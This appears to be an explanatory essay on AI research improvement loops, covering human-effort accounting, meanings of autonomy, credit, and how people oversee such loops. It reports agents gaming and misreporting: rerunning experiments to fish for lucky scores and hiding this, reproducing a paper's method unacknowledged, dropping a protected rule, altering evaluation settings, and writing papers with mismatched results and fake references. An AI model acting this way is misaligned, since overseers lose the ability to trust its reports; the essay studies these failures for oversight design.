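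The researchers correctly point out that the system would have produced the same papers without the filtering, along with others, but somebody would still have had to find the good one. The test also can't measure how removing templates affected quality, because all three papers came from the template-free mode. The models were from 2025, and scores from the team's automated reviewer suggest that newer models write better papers.

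### Asking for a new method

Most improvement loops start with a clear target. In an experiment by Prime Intellect, an AI company, agents have to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. They start from a script that needs 3,290 steps and know that a better method exists. The latest claimed record is 2,600 steps. People provide the metric, the starting program and the knowledge that improvement is possible.

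InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI, sets a less defined task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how agents had to invent a new technique for *post-training*, the further training that a language model receives after learning from large amounts of text. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Their work was compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent human-written paper that the agents had never seen. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

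InnovationEval still has a score, and the agents knew which baseline to beat. But the gain has to come from a new method, whereas in a loop like autoresearch any change that raises the score counts as progress. People had to read the agents' work because running the code can't show whether a gain came from a new method.

Neither agent came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. With similar training times, it achieved 15%. Sol also seems to have copied existing methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

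The scores in the agents' own reports looked better. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher number, and their transcripts show that they knew this would be misleading. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its report. A loop that accepted any higher score would have kept these results.

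The 15% comes from one target method and two models. The target was a published success, but many human attempts at a new method fail. The result is therefore better evidence about what these agents do when they can't find an improvement than about how far they are behind a typical researcher.

The later models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, without acknowledging it, and still fell short of the original. Fable 5 also fell short, even when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. Implementing the right idea was therefore a bottleneck, as well as finding it.

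Models do much better when people define the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight fixed research problems while a separate agent wrote the code. Sherburn measured how much computing a model needed to match the best of at least two human experts on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and a run cost about a thirtieth as much.

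Open research questions remain harder for agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test in which agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers is a small sample, though the graders knew the problems unusually well.

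Two reports from November 2026 describe shortcomings in research done by agents. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a set of 25 research challenges in which agents have 12 hours to develop their own experiments and metrics. All five models tested fell below the target. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that a study of 900 research agents found their work rigorous but less novel than that of people, and in need of human guidance.

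The outer loop could reward novelty if another model judged it, but the loop would probably learn to exploit inconsistencies in the judge's verdicts. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the evaluation set-up can produce very different verdicts.

### What people have handed over

Models have successfully taken over settings whose effects a score can measure. The evidence is best for memory and search procedures, because AIDE² chose its own and the gains held on new tasks. It is weaker for starting code. The AI Scientist can write its own, but nobody has shown that that code works as well as a human template. Even so, an engineer with a good evaluator may no longer need to tune batch sizes or write stall rules for each problem.

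People now mostly design a benchmark instead of judging each change to an agent. Weco's engineers, for example, had to assemble tasks that represented AI research, keep part of the data private and decide how much each attempt could cost. The same benchmark can be used for many agents, which reduces the work per agent, but a mistake in it affects every agent the loop selects.

When models chose the evaluator themselves, the results were poor. GPT-4o approved 101 versions of its prompt that it could not tell apart when judging blind, and the agents in InnovationEval reported gains they had identified as luck. It is less clear how well models decide when to stop. The Claude models tended to stop early, which avoided a lot of pointless editing, but without an external test Stroganov could not show whether they had stopped at the right time.

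## Measuring human effort and defining autonomous improvement

Handing part of the set-up to a model saves human time only if people don't spend as much time as they saved on other work, such as building a benchmark or checking the results. Most accounts of improvement loops report the running time, the number of experiments and the gain in score, but few report how many hours people worked, so claims about saved effort are hard to check.

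### An accounting formula

The human time in a campaign is

H = S + k × t + R

where S is the hours of set-up (including set-ups that failed), k is the number of interventions, t is the average length of one, and R is the hours of review. If n improvements survive review, each has cost H / n hours of human time.

Suppose an engineer working by hand needs m hours for each improvement that survives review, and a loop needs c hours of intervention and review for each. The loop takes less human time when

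S + c × n < m × n

or, if c is smaller than m,

n > S / (m − c)

If c is as large as m, the loop never repays its set-up time, however long it runs.

Much of c depends on the evaluator. If reviewing one accepted change takes r hours and a share q of the accepted changes survives, each surviving change requires r / q hours of review.

In a hypothetical example, set-up takes 30 hours and manual work takes 10 hours per improvement. The loop needs one hour of intervention per surviving improvement and one hour to review each accepted change. If a third of the accepted changes survive, c is 1 + 3 = 4 hours, and the loop breaks even at 30 / 6 = 5 improvements. If only a ninth survive, c is 1 + 9 = 10 hours, and the loop never breaks even. Halving the set-up time would help in the first case, but the second requires a better evaluator.

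The effort to include in S depends on who is deciding whether a run is worthwhile. Lütke could leave out the time spent writing Liquid's unit tests when considering another run, because the tests already existed. A company without tests would have to include the time to write them.

### What to count as one improvement

The formula also requires a choice of n, the number of improvements. Meta's search-ranking loop accepted 325 changes, but engineers reviewed the accumulated result as one model and tested it on live users. If the campaign had taken 650 hours of human time (another invented number), each improvement would have taken two hours with n = 325 and 650 hours with n = 1. The second count is more defensible because luck could explain many of the acceptances. The 650 hours should then be compared with the time engineers usually need to produce a model with a similar live gain.

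Human time is also only part of the cost. Li and colleagues put the computing for this campaign at about 360,000 GPU hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, that is $720,000, which would pay an engineer earning an assumed $150 an hour for more than two years of full-time work (4,800 hours). The 0.23% gain in search volume may well justify the expense, since the system handles over a billion requests a day, but a loop can save human time and still cost more than the work it replaces. *The Turing Ratio* (2003) proposes comparing the computational benefit with the whole investment, including programmer time and hardware.

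### Koza's ratio

John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, wanted to separate what a method achieves from what its user puts in. Genetic programming starts with random programs and improves them over many generations through selection, mutation and recombination. In *Human-competitive machine intelligence by means of genetic programming*, Koza (2000) used the term "high A/I ratio" to mean that an automated method delivers a lot (A) relative to the intelligence a person supplies when applying it to a particular problem (I).

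*Introduction to Genetic Programming* (Koza, 2004) lists five preparatory steps that make up the human input. Each step has a rough counterpart in an improvement loop.

| What people supply in genetic programming | Counterpart in an improvement loop |
|---|---|
| Terminals, such as input variables and constants | The inputs that the artifact receives |
| Functions that programs may use | The editable region and the permitted libraries |
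| A fitness measure | The evaluator |
| Run settings, such as population size | The search and feedback settings |
| A rule for stopping and choosing the result | The budget and the choice of the final version |

One of Koza's teaching examples searches for a program that computes x² + x + 1. A person supplies the variable x, four arithmetic operations, a measure of error, a population size of four, and a rule to stop when the total error is below 0.1. Recombining two of the random programs, x + 1 and x² + 1, produces the right answer in the next generation. The ratio is low here because the person had to know the polynomial to measure the error.

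*Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) lists eight criteria for judging A. A result is "human-competitive" if it meets any one of them. The criteria include improving on a patented invention, matching a result from a peer-reviewed journal, and competing well against people in a regulated competition. Koza counted 76 such results.

The quantity I is hard to measure because intelligence has no unit. Hours are the obvious substitute, but they can miss the most valuable contributions. In the Nikodym problem, the hint that much smaller sets were possible could have taken seconds to type, yet it changed the result far more than an hour of fixing file paths would have. Li and colleagues expect the remaining human work to need deeper expertise than the work agents take over, so hours could fall by more than the intelligence people supply.

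Language models make the ratio harder to interpret. Koza's runs began with random programs, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of published research. When models rebuilt the 2001 planning heuristic FF from memory, the ratio would have been high because the person running the loop had supplied very little, even though other people had supplied the idea 25 years earlier.

### Neglect time and fan-out

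Research on robots offers measures that need only a clock. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*, which is how long it can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. They also use *fan-out*, the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Fan-out rises with neglect time and falls with the time that each interaction takes, as Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, explain. In its simplest form,

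fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If people stepped in only between runs of Amazon's System B, its neglect time was the length of a run, one to nine hours. Amazon's engineers don't report how long they spent between runs. If they spent 30 minutes, one person could have supervised between 3 and 18 such loops. If they spent two hours, one person could have supervised from one or two loops to about five. Reducing the time people spend between runs can therefore help as much as making the loop more independent.

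These estimates are probably too high, because people sometimes had to step in during a run, and the time between two visits can be longer than the neglect time. When the evaluator began to time out, 11 experiments failed before someone intervened. The loop had stopped doing useful work at the first failure, so the hours from then until the intervention don't count as neglect time in Olsen and Goodrich's sense.

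The length of the campaign also suggests that people accounted for much of the elapsed time. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* reports that System B completed its 150 or so experiments in three weeks. Run one after another, the experiments would take between 15 and 130 of the 504 hours in three weeks, so the loop was running for at most about a quarter of the time. People may have spent the remaining hours reading results and rewriting instructions, or those hours may have been nights and time spent on other work. Either way, starting each new run sooner would have shortened the campaign more than speeding up the experiments.

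Neglect time can also be long just because experiments are slow, as they were in System A. Reporting the number of decisions along with the hours would avoid this confusion.

At Meta, engineers steered the second version of the loop by putting ideas and warnings in files that the agent read at its next iteration. This did not stop the loop, so its pauses cannot be used to tell when people intervened. The campaign lasted 31 days, but its neglect time was shorter if the loop depended on that steering. Li and colleagues give examples of these interventions but no count or dates, so readers cannot calculate the neglect time from the paper.

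### Eight minutes of running time

Nie and colleagues compared the Atari programs written by their loop with neural networks trained by two standard methods, PPO and DQN. They measured how long each run took to first reach its highest score. They scaled scores so that 0% is random play and 100% is human performance.

| Method | Median time | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by the loop | 8.3 minutes | 44.3% |
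| PPO | 219.3 minutes | 108.1% |
| DQN | 291.6 minutes | 71.5% |

PPO took 26 times as long as the loop and DQN took 35 times as long, but these ratios don't measure relative speed because the three methods reached different levels of play. A method can have a short time because it stopped improving early, at a poor score. A more useful comparison would use the time PPO took to reach 44.3%, which was probably much less than 219 minutes.

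The times also leave out human work. Nie and colleagues report that a master's student took about three days to implement the neural baselines and about two more weeks to train them, debug them and collect results. They give no such figure for the loop, although people had to divide each game's program into functions, describe the game in docstrings and write feedback messages for different score levels. Some of this may have been quick, since for the Spaceship Titanic program ChatGPT wrote the docstrings and people edited them.

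The missing number could change the comparison. The loop's median time is 211 minutes shorter than PPO's, so the loop would lose its entire lead if preparing it for one game took about three and a half hours longer than preparing PPO. A difference of that size is plausible, since three eight-hour days spread over eight games is three hours per game. The loop may instead have been easier to prepare, in which case the published comparison understates its advantage in time.

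### Eight engineer-weeks saved

Amazon's engineers estimate that autoresearch saved them about eight engineer-weeks. They added up three components:

- the engineer-equivalent of the System A experiments that failed
- the repeated tests of settings that had already failed
- the work that more than 220 experiments would have taken by hand

Counting failed and repeated experiments as savings is odd. Infrastructure faults affected 18% of at least 60 System A experiments, or about 11, and each experiment took between 9 and 19 hours. If the engineers converted machine hours into working hours, these failures would account for 2.4 to 5.1 of the eight weeks. They may have reasoned that a person would have had the same failures, but an engineer can do other work while an experiment runs.

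The third component assumes that a person would have run all the experiments, but an engineer working by hand would probably have skipped many of the repeats and marginal changes. The relevant comparison is the time a person would need to reach the same result, which might be more or less than eight weeks.

The estimate also seems to be gross, because nothing in the list subtracts the human work the loop needed. People built the repair and redirection system, rewrote the instructions and checked results between runs. The estimated saving of eight 40-hour weeks is 320 hours. If the paper's five authors had each worked just over five hours a week on the project for twelve weeks, they would have used up all of it.

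The loop may still have saved human effort. It beat a version of System A that engineers had spent four weeks on, and some of its work ran overnight. A simple log of hours spent on set-up, interventions and review would have given a better estimate than adding up experiments afterwards.

### Four meanings of "autonomous"

People use "autonomous" for at least five properties of a loop: it needs little human effort, runs without interruption, chooses its own changes, chooses its own objective or improves its own optimiser. The table applies these meanings to five loops, including AIDE², the nested loop that rewrites a research agent.

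| Loop | Runs without interruption | Chooses its own changes | Chooses its own objective | Improves its own optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Yes, for a night or longer | Yes, within one file | No | No |
| Meta's search-ranking loop | Yes, but with new guidance while it runs | Mostly, with some ideas from engineers | No | No |
| Amazon's System A | Mostly, for days | Yes, with redirection by another model | No | No |
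| Amazon's System B | Usually, for hours | Within a direction that people choose | No | No |
| AIDE² | Yes, for eight days | Yes | No | Partly |

AIDE² gets "partly" because the agents it improved did none of the rewriting in the main run.

A loop can be strong on one of these properties and weak on another. A grid search can run for a week without interruption, but it only works through a list that somebody wrote. Stroganov's experiment went further in the third column than any loop in the table because some of the models decided for themselves what counted as a better prompt, but this autonomy brought little improvement.

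Scales of automation usually rank systems along a single dimension. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's well-known scale, published in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing the whole job on its own judgement. Around the middle, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if a person approves.

This scale works well for a single decision. Meta's Auto-RecSys is near the middle when it asks a researcher to approve its code, and close to the top in its autonomous mode. A single level for a whole loop would hide too much. Autoresearch would rank near the top for choosing edits and at the bottom for choosing the objective, and an average would describe neither. The scale is more useful when applied separately to each kind of decision.

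"Autonomous improvement" therefore needs a reference point. One workable definition is that a loop improves an artifact autonomously *relative to its specification* if nobody intervenes between the start and the review and the gain survives the review. Karpathy's two-day run fits this definition, since its gains carried over to a larger model. AIDE² also fits, because its agent did better on benchmarks not used in the selection.

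The first phase of System B comes close to meeting the definition, since the agent's design changes held up when the engineers retested them on a larger dataset. But people maintained the instruction file between runs, so whether the phase qualifies depends on what they changed. The Meta campaign doesn't meet the definition because engineers supplied directions along the way, though its result has the strongest evidence of practical value among these examples.

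### Who deserves the credit

Li and colleagues argue that intellectual credit for the Meta model belongs to the people who built the loop, calibrated the objective and structured the agent's context. They call the agent "a productive tool". Their main evidence is that a redesign of the loop coincided with a rise in the acceptance rate from 15.6% to 29.6% and a fall in the agent's malformed output from 33.8% to 0.8%.

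The fall in malformed output is good evidence that the harness mattered. The acceptance rates are less informative because the objective and the size of the search also changed. The team didn't test another language model, so the results can't show whether the harness or the model contributed more.

Other researchers give more credit to the system. Koza called genetic programming "an automated invention machine", and one of his criteria is whether a result would be publishable regardless of its mechanical origin. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* credits the agent with designing the extension of System A to nearly the whole catalogue "with no human direction".

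But people had supplied the statistics that showed the agent which books were missing. If the gain required both the statistics and the agent's work, removing either would remove all of it, so dividing the credit into percentages would be arbitrary. Describing what each side did is more informative.

Comparing the finished program with the starting artifact can settle some smaller disputes about what the optimizer discovered. Nie and colleagues list aiming the ball at tunnels in the Breakout wall among the strategies "discovered by the optimizer", but the docstring they gave it already explained that vertical tunnels were valuable because they let the ball reach the high-scoring bricks. For Space Invaders, they list obeying the limit of one bullet at a time, but the starting program already contained code for it.

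The optimiser contributed by turning the advice about tunnels into working code, but it did not discover the strategy. A better example of a discovery is its Pong program, which allows a larger gap between the paddle and the ball's predicted position while the ball is far away. The starting docstring included a request for stable movement but no suggestion of this method.

Earlier researchers also deserve some of the credit. Several of Meta's accepted changes used mechanisms that the team had never tried, but the agent found these in the literature and adapted them to a large search system. The change that introduced one of them, a technique from a 2007 paper called random Fourier features, reduced the weighted error by 0.0013. The largest single reduction, 0.0041, came instead from adjusting a training setting called label smoothing.

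Credit for an idea is separate from responsibility for using it. Li and colleagues want a person to be accountable for every artifact an agent produces, which is compatible with giving the agent credit for the idea. Engineers at Meta accepted a slower search page in return for more searches, and they are responsible for that decision whoever thought of the changes.

### Contributing to progress and speeding it up

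Claims about whole laboratories also need separate measures of how much self-improvement contributes to gains and how much research speeds up. In October 2026, Google found no significant acceleration in its AI research. This seems to conflict with the November remark by Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's gains.

Both statements can be true, because AI's share of progress is different from the rate of progress. Suppose researchers used to raise a capability index by 10 points a year. If the remaining problems are harder, so researchers now add only 6 points while AI adds another 4, then AI accounts for 40% of the progress but the rate is still 10 points a year.

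Kavukcuoglu also used "recursive self-improvement" in a broad sense that still applies when people choose the objectives and steer most of the work. This is a weaker claim than saying that a system improves its own optimiser without human intervention.

Records of human hours over time would help show whether AI is mainly replacing human effort or speeding up research. If AI mainly replaces human effort, the hours needed for a given amount of progress will fall, but the pace need not change. If AI speeds up research, progress per month will rise even when the number of researchers and the amount of computing stay the same. The share of code that AI writes can increase in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish between them.

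## What people can still oversee

The number of hours people spend on a loop doesn't measure how much control they have over it. Some of those hours go into *guidance*, such as hints, starter code and staged feedback, which steers the search. Others go into *constraints*, such as fixed files, protected metrics and permissions, which limit what the loop can do or keep. A model can ignore guidance and take the search in another direction, but a constraint should block any attempt to get past it.

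A rule's wording doesn't determine whether it works as a constraint or only as guidance. Acharya and colleagues told an optimiser to leave the escalation rule in a prompt alone, but it dropped the rule anyway because nothing enforced the instruction. Agents also changed evaluation settings during the July 2026 incident covered in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). A file that people declare fixed therefore needs technical protection as well.

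### Effort without oversight

People can put a lot of work into a loop without becoming better able to check it. ShinkaEvolve's developers probably spent many early runs refining their circle-packing advice, which helped the search but didn't help anyone see what the loop was doing. Meta's engineers gave their search-ranking loop ideas and warnings throughout the campaign, but its objective still didn't account for how slow the search page was becoming.

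Some effective constraints take little work. Removing an agent's write access to the scoring code may take a minute, and the restriction then applies to every iteration, including those that run overnight.

Records of human activity can mix oversight with instruction. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) sorted about 11,000 human comments on pull requests written by AI agents. About 65% evaluated the code or dealt with the review process, but 28% gave an agent further instructions. Anyone who measured oversight by counting comments would include those instructions.

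### Five points at which to check a loop

| Point | What a person can catch there | What can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A poor metric, a missing limit, a file the model shouldn't be able to edit | Loopholes and side effects that appear only when the loop runs |
| Running log | Crashes, repeated failures, drift from the instructions | Anything the log omits or describes wrongly |
| Each accepted change | Bugs, cheating and unrequested additions in one edit | Effects that build up over many edits |
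| Final artifact | Poor results on held-out data, lost functions, excessive size | The number of attempts and the discarded results behind it |
| Decision to deploy | Effects on real users, running costs, trade-offs | Rare or slow harms, and which edit caused a problem |

Fixing a mistake in the specification before a run avoids wasting computing time on it. But Meta's first metric looked reasonable until its gains failed to carry over to live use, and the mathematician who wanted to slice a geometric figure noticed the need for partial scores only after a run. Reviewing the specification again after a short trial run would catch some of these problems.

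The running log can reveal problems that don't show up in the score. Shin found in the logs that all three of his searches had drifted away from the contract while their scores improved. But he was reading as a researcher after the searches had ended, and people seldom read logs that closely while an agent works. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely monitored action logs or reasoning traces. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, and did most of their checking afterwards. One of them estimated that agents are wrong about their own reasons in 10% of cases, so even a careful reader of the log can get a false explanation.

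Checking each accepted change works best when faults are easy to see. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, distinguish visible failures, which the checks before a merge catch, from *silent defects*, which pass them. Human reviewers are there to find the silent defects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing such defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could expose a particular fault.

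A test of the final artifact can catch damage that no single edit explains. Woods had to use his compressed language model before he discovered that it could no longer call external tools properly. Often, nobody measures the effect on users until it is time to decide whether to deploy. By then, the people deciding may see one large change with a good average result.

### AutoLR: who decides what

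A system at the Chinese company NetEase shows how these checks can fit together. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a loop that improves the recommendation models of DASHEN, NetEase's app for gaming communities. LR stands for Launch Review, the internal meeting that decides whether a new model goes to all users. AutoLR prepares candidate models for that meeting but has no part in the decision.

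| Who or what | Decides |
|---|---|
| Engineers | The objective, the offline tests, the protected metrics, the code that may change, and which candidates enter live tests |
| Deterministic controllers (ordinary programs with fixed rules) | Which ideas are eligible, when a job has run too long, what the score is, and whether the working version changes |
| Language models | What to propose, how to criticise and rank the proposals, how to write the code, and what probably caused a failure |
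| Launch Review | Whether a candidate reaches all users |

Several language models with different roles first study the same briefing separately, so that early ideas don't influence the rest. They then combine similar proposals and try to refute the ones that remain. Their ranking is only advice. A controller has already fixed the list of candidates and ignores anything outside it.

Every proposal must list the files and functions it will change. Before any training starts, a read-only check confirms that those files exist and that the proposal doesn't change the objective or the evaluation code. A model then writes the code, and ordinary software trains the new version and extracts the scores, so no model reports its own result.

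The acceptance rule combines a score with limits. Let Δ be the candidate's gain over the working version on the weighted score that the engineers defined. For each protected metric k, let εₖ be the largest decline they allow. A candidate passes the limits if

decline in metric k ≤ εₖ, for every k

If a candidate change fails any of the checks, the controller discards it. In an invented example, a protected metric may fall by at most 0.5%, so the controller discards a candidate that lowers it by 0.8%, however high its score is. If a candidate passes every check and its gain, Δ, reaches a threshold, the controller keeps the change and updates the working version. If the gain is somewhat smaller, the controller saves the candidate without changing the working version, an outcome called PACK.

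Zhang, Chen and Xiao audited several months of logs from two of the app's feeds and found 1,586 completed evaluations. The controller kept about 70 changes and saved about 160 more candidates, based on the percentages they report.

The response to a failure depended on its cause. If an idea rested on a false assumption, or the new code never took effect, the work went back to the models for a new proposal or a rewrite. The system didn't rerun unchanged code that had a reproducible bug, and it retried after temporary infrastructure faults only a limited number of times. Engineers stepped in when a failure was ambiguous or the business requirements changed. The logs can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because one candidate could produce several failure and recovery records.

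Engineers chose which candidates to test live, and Launch Review decided whether to release them fully. The paper lists nine Launch Reviews for the two feeds, each with a gain in at least one of three measures of use. It doesn't report how many candidates the engineers or Launch Review turned down, so outsiders can't judge how strict the human checks were.

The audit also found a weakness that approval at the end cannot fix. AutoLR could raise the threshold when scores were noisy, but this option was off in the configuration the team examined. One lucky run could therefore change the working version, and every later edit would build on that code. Zhang, Chen and Xiao call this the *KEEP ratchet*. They used 0.001 as a common reference for the threshold and found that the middle half of all measured gains and losses spanned about 0.0012 to 0.0013. That spread mixes real differences with chance,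 so it can't show how many of the 70 acceptances were luck. Because people still controlled releases, the main danger was a misdirected search rather than a bad model reaching users.

The records also had gaps. The team could recover the protected-metric results for only part of one feed and none of the other, and no complete, permanent record linked the offline candidates to the versions in live tests. A person at Launch Review could see that a model did well with users but couldn't reliably trace it to the experiments behind it.

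### Reviewing the result without the code and logs

Research papers written by agents show how much a reviewer can miss by looking only at the finished product. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents each write three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in all. The agents chose the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the text.

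An automated reviewer first scored the papers from the text alone. Three AI agents then reviewed each paper with access to its code and logs. Finally, two of the researchers inspected every paper and its files together.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the paper alone (0–10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs (0–10) | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Results or settings in the paper didn't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
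| Fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments departed from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

From the text alone, Claude Code's papers looked about as good as the average human submission to the ICLR conference (5.42), but the researchers found problems when they checked the files. One of the papers reported tests on 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. A paper by Kimi Code presented numbers that the agent had written into the program and varied slightly at random. The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

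The mismatch rates, which correspond to about 44 of the 117 papers, are the most informative part of the table because anyone with the files can check them. The drop in scores is harder to interpret, since different reviewers produced the two rows. Kimi Code, the most lenient of the three agents, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 6.2 with the files, higher than the average they had received without them. Nobody inspected the files behind the human papers, so the study can't compare the agents' mismatch rates with those of humans. The agents also ran on models from early 2026 or before, and newer models may fabricate less.

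Codex had a low mismatch rate, but it often presented its work as a small pilot study, which left little to fabricate and little to learn from. A reviewer who checked only for honesty would have passed many papers with weak evidence.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave the same AI auditor the same projects with and without their logs and code. Half of the projects contained a particular fault, such as training on test data. The auditor was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time with the logs and code.

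The files matter because some faults don't show in the final text. Luo and colleagues had the AI Scientist choose among five candidate projects. They had reversed the test results, so the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The system chose that candidate in 49% of 200 trials, but never when the test results agreed with the others. A reader of the resulting paper would see a good test score but couldn't tell that the system had used it to choose which project to report.

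Even with the files, the auditor raised many false alarms. It caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 projects contained a fault, the auditor would flag 78 of those and 270 sound projects. A person would still have to sort through all 348 warnings, fewer than a quarter of which would be correct.

That auditor used a 2025 model, and other results are more encouraging. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), AI evaluators reviewed research on the inner workings of AI models, along with its code and data. They agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that the human reviewers had missed. AI may therefore be most useful as a second reviewer with full access to the files, with a person following up on what it finds.

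### Hundreds of changes, one review

A loop can produce changes faster than people can read the code and logs. If people had reviewed Meta's 325 accepted changes one by one instead of as a single finished model, the review would have taken about 81 hours, or two working weeks, assuming 15 minutes per change.

Model calls are now so cheap that they hardly limit the number of proposals. AutoLR's calls cost 3 to 4 yuan per iteration, about half a US dollar, not counting the computing for training. The same amount pays for about 12 seconds of an engineer's attention at the $150 an hour assumed earlier.

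Public software projects have the same problem. OpenAI's Codex opened more than 400,000 pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub within two months of its release, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). The counts in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* imply that 39% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had a recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed 59% of the pull requests with a recorded review, and people alone reviewed 10%. Maintainers may have read others without leaving a comment, so the share reviewed is probably higher than 39%.

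Reviews of AI-written code can also take longer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers had 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on code written by people. Having a model review the code first may not save that time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

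#### Small separate changes

One common reply is to save every accepted change as its own small *commit*, a recorded step in the code's history. This helps reviewers less than one might expect, judging by an experiment in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019). In it, 28 professional developers and graduate students reviewed the same code, about 100 changed lines with three planted defects. Half received it as one pull request and half as two, separated by purpose.

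| Total for 14 reviewers | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds |

Splitting the change didn't help people find more defects. It reduced false alarms, but this result is based on seven comments and is one of several comparisons in the study. Both groups missed more than half of the defects in a short piece of code written for the experiment. The study is small and predates coding agents, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit, but it gives no reason to expect that smaller commits alone will help reviewers find the defects they now miss.

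Separate commits also let people find the source of a fault without reading every change carefully. If the final version has a fault, they can test the version halfway through the history to see which half introduced it, then repeat the process within that half. This works if a single change introduced the fault and every later version still has it. For 325 changes, the search takes at most nine tests, because 2⁹ = 512. At three and a half hours per training run, as at Meta, nine tests would take about 32 hours, a small fraction of the time the original campaign took.

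#### Readable logs

Efforts to present agents' work more clearly have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's actions. Summaries could hide mistakes in how the agent had carried out a step. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), an interface the researchers designed to help people find errors raised users' confidence more than their accuracy.

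A confident reviewer is likely to stop looking sooner, which weakens oversight. A log is more useful when both a person and a program can check it. In AutoLR, a controller reads the score directly from the run, so a person who doubts a model's summary can compare it with that score.

#### Sampling

If nobody can read every change, people can check a random sample. Suppose 16 of 325 accepted changes (5%) are faulty. A reviewer who draws 30 at random has about an 80% chance of including at least one faulty change, but may not notice the fault. The reviewers in the code-review experiment found 37 of 84 defects, or 44%. At that rate, the chance of noticing at least one faulty change falls to just under half. If only one of the 325 changes is faulty, the chance of noticing it is about 4%.

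Random sampling can show that a type of fault is common, but it is a bad way to find a single dangerous edit. To find one, it makes more sense for reviewers to read every change that touches data handling, permissions or anything near the evaluator, and to sample the rest.

Choosing the right cases for people to review can matter as much as the quality of the AI system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's. A plausible reason is that the second system gave better signals of which cases needed a person.

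### Fewer interventions or more

There are good reasons to leave a loop alone once it has started. Scores from before and after an unplanned change may no longer measure the same thing. Shin could compare his three searches because all ran under one contract. Frequent steering also makes it harder to tell what the loop achieved by itself, and it can lower the score, as one redirection by Amazon's engineers did.

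Agents can go wrong when nobody corrects them, which is the argument for people stepping in more often. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents handled dead ends badly, drifted from their instructions and misjudged what would count as publishable research. The same failures appeared with a second model in a different harness. A person who checked in during the six days of work could probably have stopped some of the wasted effort, though the researchers didn't test this. *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field, concludes that more automation can hide failures without removing them, and it favours collaboration under human control.

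Much of the conflict disappears if people plan the interruptions. Luo and colleagues mention two research systems, Carl and Zochi, in which experts have to verify the work after the idea, experiment and writing stages. Every run has the same checks, so the runs stay comparable. If people find at a check that the objective is wrong, they can start a new run and score the old best version again under the new objective. Repairs shouldn't have to wait for a planned check, since stopping Amazon's loop as soon as its evaluator broke would not have reduced consistency.

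Adding more checkpoints has limits. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate computers, which found that the choice of method affected how often people encountered a problematic action more than it affected their ability to correct one. An extra pause gives a reviewer another chance to see a bad change, but the reviewer still needs the code, the test results and enough time to recognise it.
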